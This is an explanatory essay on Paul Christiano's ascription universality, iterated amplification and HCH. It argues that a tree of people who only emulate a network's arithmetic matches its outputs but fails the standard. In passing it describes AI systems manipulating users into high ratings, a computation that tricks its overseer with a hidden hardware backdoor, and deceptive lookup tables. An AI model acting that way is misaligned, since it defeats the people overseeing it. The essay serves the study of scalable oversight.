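# Ascription universality, and why an overseer that only runs a network's arithmetic fails it

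## What is the overseer, and what is it meant to oversee?

Ascription universality is a standard for systems that supervise other systems, chiefly in the training of artificial intelligence. An overseer meets it if it is better informed than the computation it supervises, whatever beliefs an observer might reasonably ascribe to that computation. Paul Christiano proposed the standard in January 2019, in *Towards formalizing universality*. He ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI (Filan, 2021), where alignment means, roughly, getting an AI system to try to do what the people running it want. He called his definition "preliminary" and chose a clumsy name partly to save a nicer one for a better definition.

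He imagined the overseer as a very large number of people answering a question together, or a machine that has learned to answer as they would. The system being overseen is usually a neural network.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A unit of the network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple threshold function. A common choice, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a ReLU unit with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −1 computes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and outputs 0. If the second weight were 1, it would output 3.5.

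Networks stack these units in layers, and the number of weights grows quickly. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a question-answering network that is tiny by present standards. Each of its layers contains a block that turns 512 numbers into 2,048 and those into 512 new ones, and that block alone has about two million weights. The layers also contain other operations, including an "attention" step that lets one part of the input draw on another, but once the weights are set, all of it is arithmetic.

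The designers of a network choose its layout, a set of examples and a measure of error. A training procedure then starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly to reduce the error. Christiano describes this process more abstractly as searching through simple programs until one predicts the labels of a set of images well, then running that program on a new image. The search finds a program that works without requiring anyone to find out why it works.

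His example is an image classifier that may have learned to respond to a particular curve common in pictures labeled "dog". An observer could fairly say that the classifier "believes" the curve is there in a new picture, and would have some reason to trust that belief because the classifier did well on many earlier pictures. But no designer programmed the classifier to detect the curve, and a designer could read every weight and still not know that it does.

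This is why the computation under oversight, which Christiano calls C, is usually training a network and then running it on new inputs. Considered apart from its training, the network is just a set of numbers that nobody has any particular reason to believe.

### Iterated amplification

Training requires a way to score a system's output. In Go, a short program can determine who won, and for labelling photographs, a person can supply the right answer. Neither method works for some tasks. If a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better, one person can't take in everything that matters, and data on the results arrives about ten years too late. Engineers then tend to use a proxy they can measure, such as how satisfied users report being. Christiano and his co-authors warn that an AI system optimizing hard for reported satisfaction may end up manipulating users into giving high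 ratings.

Christiano and colleagues propose iterated amplification, which starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that is supposed to learn to answer questions. Given a question Q, H thinks of a subquestion that would help, puts it to a copy of X, and reads the answer. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then settles on an answer to Q. They write Amplify^H(X) for the combination of H and the copies of X. X then trains on the results to produce the final answer directly from Q, without subquestions, and the improved X assists H in the next round.

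At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to answer those. H can then answer slightly harder questions correctly by splitting them into easier ones that X can answer reliably, and X learns the harder ones as well. The amplified system stays slightly ahead of X throughout. To reduce the human's work, a second model learns to imitate H's part (choosing subquestions and combining the answers) and produces most of the training data.

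OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), for example, splits the task of defending a collection of servers and routers into questions about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After enough further splitting, someone only has to judge whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

The 2018 experiments were much simpler than that. In one of them the model saw a permutation σ, a rule that shuffles up to 64 items, and had to say where item x ends up after k shuffles. The decomposition is a single line of algebra:

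σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

Shuffling 2k times can be split into shuffling k times and then k times again, which takes two calls to X, each on a question half the size. Across five toy tasks of this kind, X learned almost as quickly as a model trained directly on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-coded algorithm took the human's place as H in all of these experiments, and the researchers say their results give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

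The overseer in this scheme is the amplified system, a person together with the current assistants. It supplies the answers that X learns from. In the version that Hubinger (2020) analyses in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, it also periodically inspects the model for deception or other dangerous behavior. Hubinger points out that this overseer is always at least as strong as whatever the model was learning to imitate, but that the model may find a much more compact way of doing what the overseer does and so become stronger than the overseer. The model more or less has to find a more compact way, or training would be too inefficient to be worth doing.

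Christiano and his co-authors had already noticed that training discards the decomposition, and that the procedure X ends up with will generally not mirror it. So X can have learned every answer from a chain of small, sensible human steps and still contain a method that no human has looked at.

According to *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, the approach aims only to produce an agent as capable as some known machine-learning algorithm that lacks the approach's safeguards. Christiano does not claim that the agent could solve every problem a human can, or that it would never do anything catastrophic.

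### HCH

If training worked perfectly, the model would answer exactly as a person who could consult it would. Amplifying the model would then change nothing, so it would be a fixed point of the amplification step. Christiano calls this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and Hubinger describes it as "a massive tree of humans" consulting one another. HCH can't be built, because reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. But people can prove things about it, which gives them an idea of what amplification could do at its best.

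If each person asks ten subquestions and the tree extends six levels below the person at the top, it contains 1,111,111 people, all copies of the same person.

Suppose the question is whether there is a cat in a picture. The person at the top might ask a copy whether the animal has pointy ears. That copy asks another whether two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The questions keep splitting until a copy only has to look at a single pixel and report how bright it is. Each copy then uses the answers it receives to answer whoever asked it.

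Christiano drew the example from a game in which two debaters argue about an image in front of a judge, who may look at one pixel if they still disagree at the end. He had played three rounds and thought that an honest debater could win quite easily, which he took as a strong hint that amplification could classify images. Three rounds is not much evidence, but the example does show that every question in a decomposition is supposed to mean something to the person who has to answer it.

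It also matters how much each person can see. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes two pictures of the overseer that are easy to confuse when reading Christiano. In one, each person has between fifteen minutes and a day and can look at as much of the material as time allows. In the other, each person only sees inputs from a limited set. This protects against an input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, that would corrupt whoever read it and then spread through the tree. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs (about 10 words of ordinary English text) would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ (about 38 words) probably would not.

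The set of possible inputs is so limited that one could write down in advance what the person would do with each, and replace the person with the resulting lookup table. If such a tree understands anything, the understanding must come from how its pieces fit together rather than from any one person in it.

### Two meanings of "universal"

The older meaning of universality comes from the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine can run the program of any other Turing machine, and a system is computationally universal if it can carry out any computation, given enough steps and memory. It is easy to show that HCH is universal in this sense, because any calculation breaks down into steps as small as "multiply these two numbers", a person can do each step, and the tree can have as many people as there are steps.

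Hubinger uses "universal" in roughly this sense when he asks whether HCH is universal enough to solve the hard problems people want advanced AI for. He worries that a tree of people might be unable to replicate flashes of intuition. A quick reply is that if the intuition is inside a trained network, the tree could be given the weights and do the arithmetic itself.

Ascription universality is about what the overseer knows. Hubinger's restatement in *Nuances with ascription universality* is that a system has the property if, from our perspective, its explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could ascribe to it. Christiano's version compares the overseer with the computation. The overseer is credited only with what it states when asked, while an observer may use any reasonable method to infer the computation's beliefs from its answers, its choices or its internal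 workings. The overseer therefore has to be able to tell us about the curve if the classifier can be said to know about it.

Christiano's post opens by asking whether large enough teams of humans can "carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning", then asks whether some kinds of reasoning work even though humans "fundamentally can't understand" them. The second question shifts from carrying out reasoning to understanding it. For much everyday reasoning the two go together, because someone who has worked through a proof usually knows what it proves. But someone could do all of a neural network's arithmetic without understanding its reasoning. Christiano does keep the efficiency requirement from Turing machines. A universal machine runs other machines with only a modest slowdown, and he would like an overseer that is only slightly more powerful than the computation it oversees.

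Christiano also writes that the alignment of iterated amplification "largely depends on" whether HCH is ascription universal, but the simple argument shows only that HCH can match the classifier's abilities. A big enough tree, given the classifier's weights and a photograph, can run the network's arithmetic. Each copy multiplies, adds and passes a number along, and the one at the top reads off "dog". The tree will give the same label as the classifier for every photograph. But if it is asked whether the picture contains the curve, none of the copies will know, because they have seen only numbers. The tree therefore fails Christiano's standard. To meet it, the tree would have to work out what the numbers mean, and whether it has the resources to do that is an open question.

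## How can a tree of people compute whatever a network computes?

Suppose a bank screens payments with a very small neural network. It takes three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each of them 0 or 1, with no labels to explain what they stand for. It computes two hidden values (intermediate results inside the network) and then an output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

y = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

If y is 1 the bank approves the payment, and if y is 0 the bank holds it.

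Three people can run this network, with one sum each. The person at the top works out y, after asking one copy for h1 and another for h2. The copy who works out h1 receives two numbers and an instruction: add them, subtract 1, and answer 0 if the result is negative. The instruction doesn't mention payments. Here is what the three of them write down for two different payments:

| Worker | Payment (1, 1, 0) | Payment (0, 0, 1) |
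|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, so 0 |
| h2 | 0 | 1 |
| y | 1 − 1 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 |

The bank holds both payments, but the hidden values differ. In the first case h1 brought the output down to zero, and in the second h2 did. Of the eight possible inputs, the network approves (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) and holds the other five. The tree gives the same answer every time because the people in it do the same sums. This is blind emulation, in which people carry out a network's arithmetic without having to know what a number such as h1 means.

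A bigger network needs more people, but each person's job stays about as easy. A unit with 512 inputs takes 512 multiplications and about as many additions. At ten seconds per operation, one person can do 90 in fifteen minutes, so about a dozen people can share the unit. People can also split up calculations with large numbers. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought of Christiano's ideas and its own, describes a person working out 351 × 5,019 by asking copies of themselves for smaller products such as 300 × 5,019. Even people limited to 10⁸ possible inputs could do the work, because there are only a million pairs of three-digit numbers, and each pair could come with any of a hundred instructions.

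In the payment network only one person needs each hidden value, but in a larger network each value typically feeds every unit in the next layer. If every copy asks afresh for the values it needs, the number of calls multiplies at each layer. With 12 layers of 512 units, the people at the bottom would look up about 3 × 10³² input values to produce a single output number. The tree can avoid this by saving answers and reusing them, which Ought lists as caching. Alternatively, one copy can hand the complete list of results so far to the next copy to continue.

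### One step per person

The idea of handing on unfinished work is older than electronic computers. In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) imagined a "computer", which then meant a person who calculates. This person can always stop, "go away and forget all about it", and come back later, as long as they leave a note saying how to continue. Turing supposed that the person does one step per sitting, and that each note contains instructions for carrying out one step and writing the next note. The note and the symbols on the page then determine the whole state of the calculation, so someone else could do the next sitting equally well.

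A Turing machine does this without the person. It has a tape divided into cells, a head over one cell, and a state. At each step, the machine looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed table of rules, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move the head and the next state. The machine stops when it reaches a state that means "accept" or "reject".

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) describes how HCH can simulate such a machine. The person at the top passes the question to a copy, along with the machine's starting state and a blank tape. The copy looks up the rule, performs one step and checks the new state. If it is an accept or reject state, the copy answers. Otherwise the copy sends the new state and tape to another copy and returns the answer it gets back. A copy with one step left answers correctly. If copies with n steps left answer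 correctly, so does a copy with n + 1, because it performs its own step and relays a correct answer. By induction, the person at the top gets the machine's answer.

What this arrangement can solve depends on how much one copy can pass to another. Hubinger measures it in complexity classes, which group yes-or-no problems by the resources they take as the question gets longer. Four of them matter here:

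- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in the question's length, such as its square or cube.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXP contains the problems that a program can solve in exponentially many steps, 2 raised to some polynomial in the question's length.
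- R contains every decidable problem, meaning every problem for which some program always stops eventually with the right answer.

Each class includes the ones before it. In the version known as weak HCH, the copies exchange plain text, so each one has to write out the entire tape for the next. A person with polynomial time can only copy a tape of polynomial length, so the proof reaches PSPACE.

In July 2020 Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* raised this to EXP with a method in which nobody copies the tape. A person who wants to know the machine's state at step i asks what state it was in at step i − 1, what symbol was under the head, and what symbols were on either side, then applies the rule table. To find the symbol in some other cell, a person also asks about the step before, allowing for how far the head moved. The questions continue back to step 0, where everyone knows the answer because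 the tape is blank. Each question stays short because even after a trillion steps the step number has only 13 digits. But the number of questions more than doubles with each step back unless the tree reuses its answers.

HCH can solve any problem in R if people can pass each other pointers. A pointer is a label for a piece of text, and the recipient can open it or pass it along unopened. Hubinger calls this version strong HCH. He stores a Turing machine's tape as a chain of pointers starting at the head, so each person opens only the nearby cells. The tape can then be any length, and the tree can run any program known to halt. Ought reaches the same conclusion by assigning each person one step of a universal Turing machine.

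Running a trained network takes a fixed, known number of steps, so it needs nothing like EXP or R. Pointers still matter for emulating one. Ought points out that without them the first person couldn't receive a list of a million items to sort, and a network's weights make a much longer list.

In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a paper on debates between AI systems, Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some reasoning might not break down into steps a human can judge. A theorem that assumes such steps would not apply to that reasoning. They reply with the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. The thesis isn't needed for a neural network, which is already a list of multiplications and additions.

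### What the proofs assume

Hubinger assumes a human who can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder. The human can ask the model questions during training and get answers, however much computation they take. A training scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which any optimal model answers correctly. An optimal model is a perfectly trained one, which answers as HCH would. The human needn't be able to check the answer. The results are lower bounds, so the schemes might be able to solve more problems.

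Real people fall well short of the first assumption. One commenter on the post said he could solve small instances of some problems thought to be outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though that problem is in P. A complexity class describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, so it doesn't determine which instances a person can solve with a fixed amount of time and patience.

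Another objection in the comments was that these proofs work by simulating Turing machines, which the commenter didn't expect any of the schemes to do in practice. He found the earlier PSPACE proof for debate more convincing. In that proof, two debaters narrow a disagreement down to a single point, which is also why people expect debate to reward honesty. Hubinger replied that the proofs are best read as something like analogies that help show how powerful the proposals are in theory.

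I think the objection is right about HCH as a way of answering ordinary questions.

 It matters less for blind emulation, where step-by-step simulation is the whole method and the only claim is that the outputs will match.

In the same thread, another commenter worried that safety arguments about the perfectly trained limit might not apply to any model that someone could build. Hubinger agreed with the gist and said that such schemes also need some guarantees that hold away from the limit.

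### The cost in labour

Theory of this kind tends to leave out the human's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) makes that point about earlier work on debate and proposes counting the bits a judge has to inspect. For blind emulation, the human time required is easy to work out.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations in a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. These networks process text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. With N weights, one token takes roughly

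2N + 2 × (layers) × (tokens of context) × (width)

operations. The 2N is there because each weight requires one multiplication and one addition. The other term comes from attention, and it is often small: for a network with 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and 1,024 tokens of context, it adds about 5% to the total. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still counts two operations per weight per token.

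Suppose a network has a billion weights and a person needs ten seconds for each operation. One token takes 2 × 10⁹ operations, which is 2 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 630 years of labour without a break. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 317,000 years. Many people working at once could make the wait far shorter, because the units within a layer don't depend on one another, but the total labour would be the same. A billion weights is also not many, since Kaplan and colleagues were already training networks with 1.5 billion in 2020.

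People also make mistakes, and one slip per thousand operations would mean two million errors per token. Some would be harmless, such as a small slip in a sum that ReLU sets to zero, but others would spread through every later layer. Ought notes that the chance of a failure somewhere rises with the number of calls, so a scheme like this has to increase reliability along with capability.

Some evidence suggests that a tree of workers can compute whatever a network computes, at least when the workers are language models. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits a long task into the smallest possible subtasks. This creates more places to fail, but it lets the system correct errors at each step. The system also discards answers whose form suggests a mistake, particularly one that several workers are likely to share.

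Such checking could greatly reduce the tree's errors. Suppose seven people do each operation independently and the majority answer wins. The result can be wrong only if at least four of them slip, which happens with a probability of about 35 × (1/1,000)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The expected number of errors per token drops from two million to 0.07, while the labour rises to about 4,400 years. But the slips have to be independent, and the people in HCH are copies of one person, so a vote won't correct a mistake that person always makes, such as getting 7 × 8 wrong.

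All of this assumes someone gives the tree the weights. Without them, the person at the top can't know what the network learned from its data, so the tree would have to emulate the training too. Training takes about 6N operations per token, three times as many as running the network. *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains that after the forward run, training also requires computing how the error changes with each layer's weights and inputs, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward run.

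The dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used had 22.9 billion tokens. One pass through it with a billion-weight network takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or 44 trillion years of labour at ten seconds per operation. To end up with exactly the same weights, the tree would also need the same random starting weights, order of examples and rounding rules.

None of these numbers affects the result in principle. Given a trained network's weights, or everything needed to repeat its training, a large enough tree can produce the network's output on every input, as long as the people follow the emulation instructions and their errors don't change the output. The tree then has capability parity with the network, meaning it can do any task as well as the network can.

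## What does ascription universality require of an overseer?

Christiano's standard compares what the overseer and the computation believe, so matching the computation's capabilities isn't enough to meet it. The comparison requires a way for an observer to find out what each of them believes, and *Towards formalizing universality* uses very different methods for the two.

### What the overseer believes

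We can find out what the overseer believes by asking it. Christiano fixes a language, L, for this, which could be English with compound terms of any length. If someone asks the overseer whether there are infinitely many twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13) and it answers "probably, though it's hard to be sure", that answer is its belief about twin primes.

Treating stated answers as beliefs is a poor general account of belief. Someone who speaks only Spanish would seem to believe almost nothing when questioned in English, and a liar would seem to believe the lies. Christiano knows this, but he only wants a sufficient condition. If the overseer's stated answers are good enough, nobody needs to look further. Anyone who uses the overseer to train another system will be working from its answers anyway.

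The method allows a little inference about beliefs that L can't express. Suppose the overseer has a concept of a fault in power grids, and L has no words for it. Nobody can ask about the fault directly, but the overseer's answers about which grids will fail in January may depend on what it believes about the fault, and an observer can infer something about that belief from those answers.

### What the computation believes

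For the computation, C, Christiano allows any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs. He gives examples of four kinds.

An observer can give C questions in some encoding and treat its outputs as answers. This is like the method for the overseer, except that the observer chooses the encoding to suit C. The observer can also infer which beliefs about hidden facts would explain the answers.

Another method ascribes beliefs to C based on its choices. For example, we can give a chess program a position, see what move it makes, assume it is trying to win, and work out what it would have to believe for that move to make sense. It might have to believe that black wins a particular line of play, or something more general, like "a pawn is worth 3 tempi" (a tempo is a turn's worth of progress). The program may have no way to state either belief, since it only outputs moves.

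An observer can also judge what C knows by looking at what its output depends on. If C returns 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have returned 0 if 113,327 had been composite (a product of smaller whole numbers), the observer can say C "knows" that 113,327 is prime. The observer can't say this of a program that returns 1 for every number, since it would have returned 1 either way. If C would only probably have returned 0, the observer can say C knows that the number is probably prime. But 113,327 is prime as a matter of arithmetic, so the observer has to imagine arithmetic being different, and Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise.

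He points readers to a related idea in *Knowledge is Freedom*, which defines knowing something as having a set of available policies that is "closed under conditionals dependent on that thing". A policy assigns an action to each possible state of the world. For example, someone might have two policies available, always carrying an umbrella and never carrying one. To combine these into a policy of carrying it only when it rains, they need to know whether it is raining.

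Finally, an observer can ascribe beliefs to C under particular conditions, or to one part of C. If a program answers questions differently in Spanish and English, the observer can ascribe a separate set of beliefs to it in each language. If part of a program arranges data in memory well, the observer can ascribe to that part beliefs about how the rest of the program will use the data. In a neural network, the part could be a small group of units whose values never appear in the output.

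Christiano describes these methods as hypothetical procedures for defining the standard, so nobody has to be able to run them on a real network. He thinks different methods would ascribe different beliefs even to the same human, and he doesn't single out any one of them as giving what the person "really" believes. The overseer has to do better than all of them, including odd ones. For example, an observer could treat the chess program as trying to look like a human player, and infer what it believes about human players.

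The word "reasonable" excludes methods in which the observer does the hard work and then credits the result to C, though Christiano defines the word only through examples.

### Comparing two sets of beliefs

Once both sides have beliefs, the definition needs a criterion for when one side is better informed than the other. Christiano rejects requiring the better-informed side to be more accurate about everything. He calls this "totally unachievable", because learning a true fact almost always makes some estimates less accurate.

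Someone who knows more and reasons correctly can still make a worse estimate. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and X is the number of heads. Ana sees only the first coin, which lands heads. She expects 1.5 heads in total, one from the coin she saw and half a head on average from the other. If the second coin lands tails, X is 1, so Ana is off by half a head. A person who saw neither coin would have expected 1 head, which is exactly right.

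Christiano therefore brings in a judge. The judge has expectations too, written 𝔼, and these are the vantage point from which the judge compares the other two sets, 𝔼¹ and 𝔼². He says that 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The symbols mean the following:

- X is any number that someone could be uncertain about, as long as it stays within fixed limits. It can also stand for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a picture contains a certain curve, if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The expected value of X is then the probability of yes.
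- 𝔼[X] is the judge's expectation of X, the average of its possible values weighted by how likely the judge thinks each one is.
- 𝔼¹[X] is what the first believer expects X to be. The judge may not know this number, so the judge can have an expectation about it as well, which is 𝔼[𝔼¹[X]].
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about what the two believers think, and the vertical bar means "given that".

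The left side is the judge's best guess at X after learning Φ. The right side is the judge's best guess, given the same information, at what the first believer expects X to be. If the two are always equal, nothing the judge could learn about the two sets of beliefs would make the judge think 𝔼¹ was too high or too low.

"Nice" is a technical restriction on Φ. Christiano treats each set of beliefs as an infinite table of numbers, and says that Φ should be something like "simple to define and open in the product topology". Roughly, whenever an open property holds, someone could confirm it by reading a finite number of entries in the tables to a finite precision. For example, "𝔼¹[X] is between 0.9 and 1.1" is open, but "𝔼¹[X] is exactly 1" is not, because however many decimal places someone had read, the next one could still show a difference. The restriction is partly meant to avoid paradoxes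 when X depends on what the believers themselves think.

### The coins, with a judge

Now suppose a third person, Ben, sees both coins. Ben's expectations are 𝔼¹ and Ana's are 𝔼². The judge sees neither coin but knows who can see what. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| First coin, second coin | X | Ana expects (𝔼²[X]) | Ben expects (𝔼¹[X]) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
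| Heads, tails | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Ben's expectation equals X in every row. Whatever the judge learns about Ana and Ben can only rule out some rows, and X and Ben's expectation have the same average over the rows that remain. So the two sides of the formula are equal for every Φ.

To dominate, Ben also has to pass the test for every other quantity. He does if Ana, Ben and the judge start with the same beliefs and differ only in which coins they have seen. Ana's and Ben's beliefs then depend only on the coins, so any information about those beliefs is information about the coins, which Ben has already taken into account.

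Ana doesn't dominate Ben. To test her, we put her expectation in place of his on the right side of the formula and tell the judge that Ana expects about 1.5 heads while Ben expects about 1. The only outcome that fits is heads then tails, so the judge now expects X to be 1. Ana's expectation is 1.5, so the two sides differ.

Ana would pass if the judge heard only from her. When she expects 1.5, the coins landed either heads, heads or heads, tails, and the average of X over those two outcomes is 1.5. The judge has good reason to trust Ana until Ben gives his opinion, so Φ has to cover both sets of beliefs. An overseer can give honest, well-calibrated answers and still fail this test if learning what the computation believes would change the judge's mind.

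Suppose also that Cal sees only the second coin. Ana and Cal have equally good information, and neither dominates the other. If each expects 1.5 heads, then each has seen heads, so the judge concludes that X is 2, more than either expects. An overseer can be in Ana's position even if it knows many things that the network doesn't. If the network knows one relevant fact that the overseer lacks, the overseer fails for any quantity that depends on that fact.

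Two believers can also give the same numbers without deserving the same trust. Suppose someone who has seen neither coin guesses heads then tails, and happens to be right. The guesser's expectations about the coins match Ben's exactly, but the judge knows how each of them arrived at those expectations and trusts only Ben's. Christiano says that dominance is a property of how the beliefs are described. If one program has an answer written into it and another estimates the same answer through a long computation, the judge may trust only the second.

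Philosophers have studied similar rules as principles for deferring to experts. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) points out that many experts are "modest", meaning they are not certain that they deserve deference, and that the most popular principles become inconsistent when applied to such experts. Ben is certain that he deserves deference about the coins.

### Why the generous reading isn't absurd

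The formula also explains why Christiano can be so generous in ascribing beliefs to C. One commenter on his post asked whether a program that adds two numbers has a belief about the rules of addition. Christiano replied that an observer could ascribe any fixed belief to it, including beliefs about "what kinds of operations will please God", without making the overseer's job harder.

In the coin example, suppose an observer says that some program believes both coins landed heads, regardless of how they landed. Learning about this belief tells the judge nothing about the coins, so the judge has no reason to move away from Ben's estimate. A computation C is hard to dominate only when it has done something that makes its beliefs accurate.

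But then the standard might be too easy to meet. The judge only cares about C's beliefs if there is some reason to trust them, and if the judge can see that a method is trustworthy, it seems the overseer could use that method too.

Christiano answers with the example of his image classifier. Its record gives the judge a reason to trust what it has detected, even though nobody knows what that is. A more sophisticated classifier might draw long chains of conclusions about a scene, starting from premises that had worked on the training images. The overseer has to be able to state these conclusions too, rather than dismiss them as opaque.

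He considered limiting the standard to computations of this form, which search for a program that works and then run it. He didn't, partly because the same kind of selection can happen inside something larger. In a large enough group of people, for example, ideas that spread well will outlast others, and an observer might ascribe beliefs to the group as a whole that none of its members hold.

### Why there is a family of overseers

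No single overseer can dominate every computation, because for any overseer there are computations with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, A[C], in which the overseer A is more powerful when the computation C is more demanding.

A should still not need to be much more powerful than C. In the comments, Christiano says he is aiming for an overseer with budget kn for a computation with budget n, where k is a constant greater than 1. The size of k matters a lot if someone also wants to oversee the overseer. Ten levels of oversight take about 2.6 times the original budget if k is 1.1, and ten billion times the original budget if k is 10.

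The family comes in an idealised and a practical version.

In the idealised version, the overseer A[C] depends only on the complexity of C. Christiano's example is a debate with perfect debaters. He hopes that a debate with n rounds would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of "alternation". Alternation is the reasoning used in games like chess, where a player looks for a move that leaves a working follow-up to every possible reply, with each round adding another layer.

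Another idealised overseer uses HCH twice. One function, Info, rates a piece of advice for a question Q, and another, Answer, answers Q with the help of the advice that Info rated highest:

A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*), where a* is the advice a that maximises Info(a, Q)

The search covers pieces of advice about as long as a description of C. If that description takes 1,000 bits, there are about 10³⁰¹ candidates, so the search would need an optimizer that nobody can build.

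In the practical version, A may also use C as a hint. If C trains a network and then runs it, the overseer might be a debate in which the debaters share the network's weights and internal values throughout training and can cite examples from the dataset. It might also be HCH with interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a network's internal values represent. A tree of people that receives a network's weights and does its arithmetic also uses C as a hint.

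Christiano doesn't expect a practical overseer to be universal unless the corresponding idealised one is. He therefore asks first whether the scheme would work with perfect optimization, and then whether shared weights or interpretability can do well enough when optimization is imperfect. He thought none of his practical suggestions would plausibly be universal without some additional mechanism.

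### The full definition

Write 𝔼ᴬ for the beliefs that A[C] states when someone questions it in L, and 𝔼ᶜ for a set of beliefs that some reasonable method ascribes to C. A[C] epistemically dominates C if 𝔼ᴬ dominates every such 𝔼ᶜ from the judge's vantage point. The family A[·] is ascription universal, relative to 𝔼 and L, if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C. In full, this means that

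𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

for every C, every reasonable ascription of beliefs to C, every bounded X and every nice Φ.

Christiano was asked in the comments how C might "trick" its overseer, and gave the example of a C that proposes a design for a computer with a hidden backdoor, which an attacker could use to take it over. If the backdoor will work, then A[C] will know about it. The definition is relative to the judge, so it only supports the conclusion that the judge doesn't expect such a trick to succeed. C could still succeed by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that happens to be true.

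Luck becomes a bigger problem if someone tries many computations and keeps the one that fools the overseer. Christiano therefore treats the entire process, including the selection, as C. He takes the same approach to a case Hubinger raises in *Nuances with ascription universality*. Suppose someone replaces a deceptive system with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The table does no thinking, so an observer who looks only at its internal reasoning will find no hidden beliefs, but it behaves just as deceptively. Hubinger thinks training could produce something like this, for instance when a network learns to imitate a more powerful system. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate but the process that produced it may not be, so the overseer should have to dominate the process.

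Hubinger compared a single system's stated beliefs with the other beliefs an observer could ascribe to it, so a system that knew very little would pass if it stated everything it knew. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, although harder to use in his own arguments. He mentioned that Geoffrey Irving, then a colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure".

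Christiano's definition applies the generous reading to C and the strict one to A, so a computation can fail to dominate an exact copy of itself. For example, suppose the same chess program fills both roles, and the question is whether black wins a certain line of play. As C, the program is credited with believing that black wins, because its moves make sense only if it believes that, and a judge who knows its record will take the belief seriously. As A, it has to answer the question in English, but it can only output a move.

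## Why does running the network's arithmetic fail the criterion?

The bank's payment network shows what a tree of people misses when it only does the arithmetic. The hidden value h1 is 1 when x1 and x2 are both 1, h2 is a copy of x3, and either one is enough to hold a payment. Suppose x1 means the payment came from a phone the customer has never used before, x2 means someone changed the account's password that day, and x3 means a field on the payment form is empty. The training examples were old payments that bank staff had marked "approve" or "hold" without giving reasons. Thieves who take over an account tend to produce the first two signs together, so training produced a hidden value that responds to the pair, though nobody designed it to detect stolen accounts. The people in the tree receive only the weights and three unlabelled numbers, so they don't know that h1 detects stolen accounts.

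They still give the right outputs, including "hold" for both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Only the first has h1 = 1, but the bank can't use the tree to work out which of the two customers it should phone about a theft.

An observer can ascribe more than this to the network. When h1 is 1, the observer says the network believes the payment probably comes from a stolen account. When h1 is 0, the observer says the network believes it doesn't. Christiano excludes ascriptions that do the hard computation themselves, but this one applies the same fixed translation to every payment, and the network sorts the payments. The ascription only has to exist, so it counts even though nobody at the bank has noticed what h1 responds to.

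### What the judge expects

Suppose h1 and h2 were never both 1 in 300 payments that the network held. The tree's only information about theft is the bank's statement that three in ten held payments come from stolen accounts, so it gives the same answer for all 300.

| | h1 = 1 | h1 = 0 | All held payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| From stolen accounts | 90 | 0 | 90 |
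| Probability of theft ascribed to the network | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 on average |
| Probability of theft stated by the tree | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

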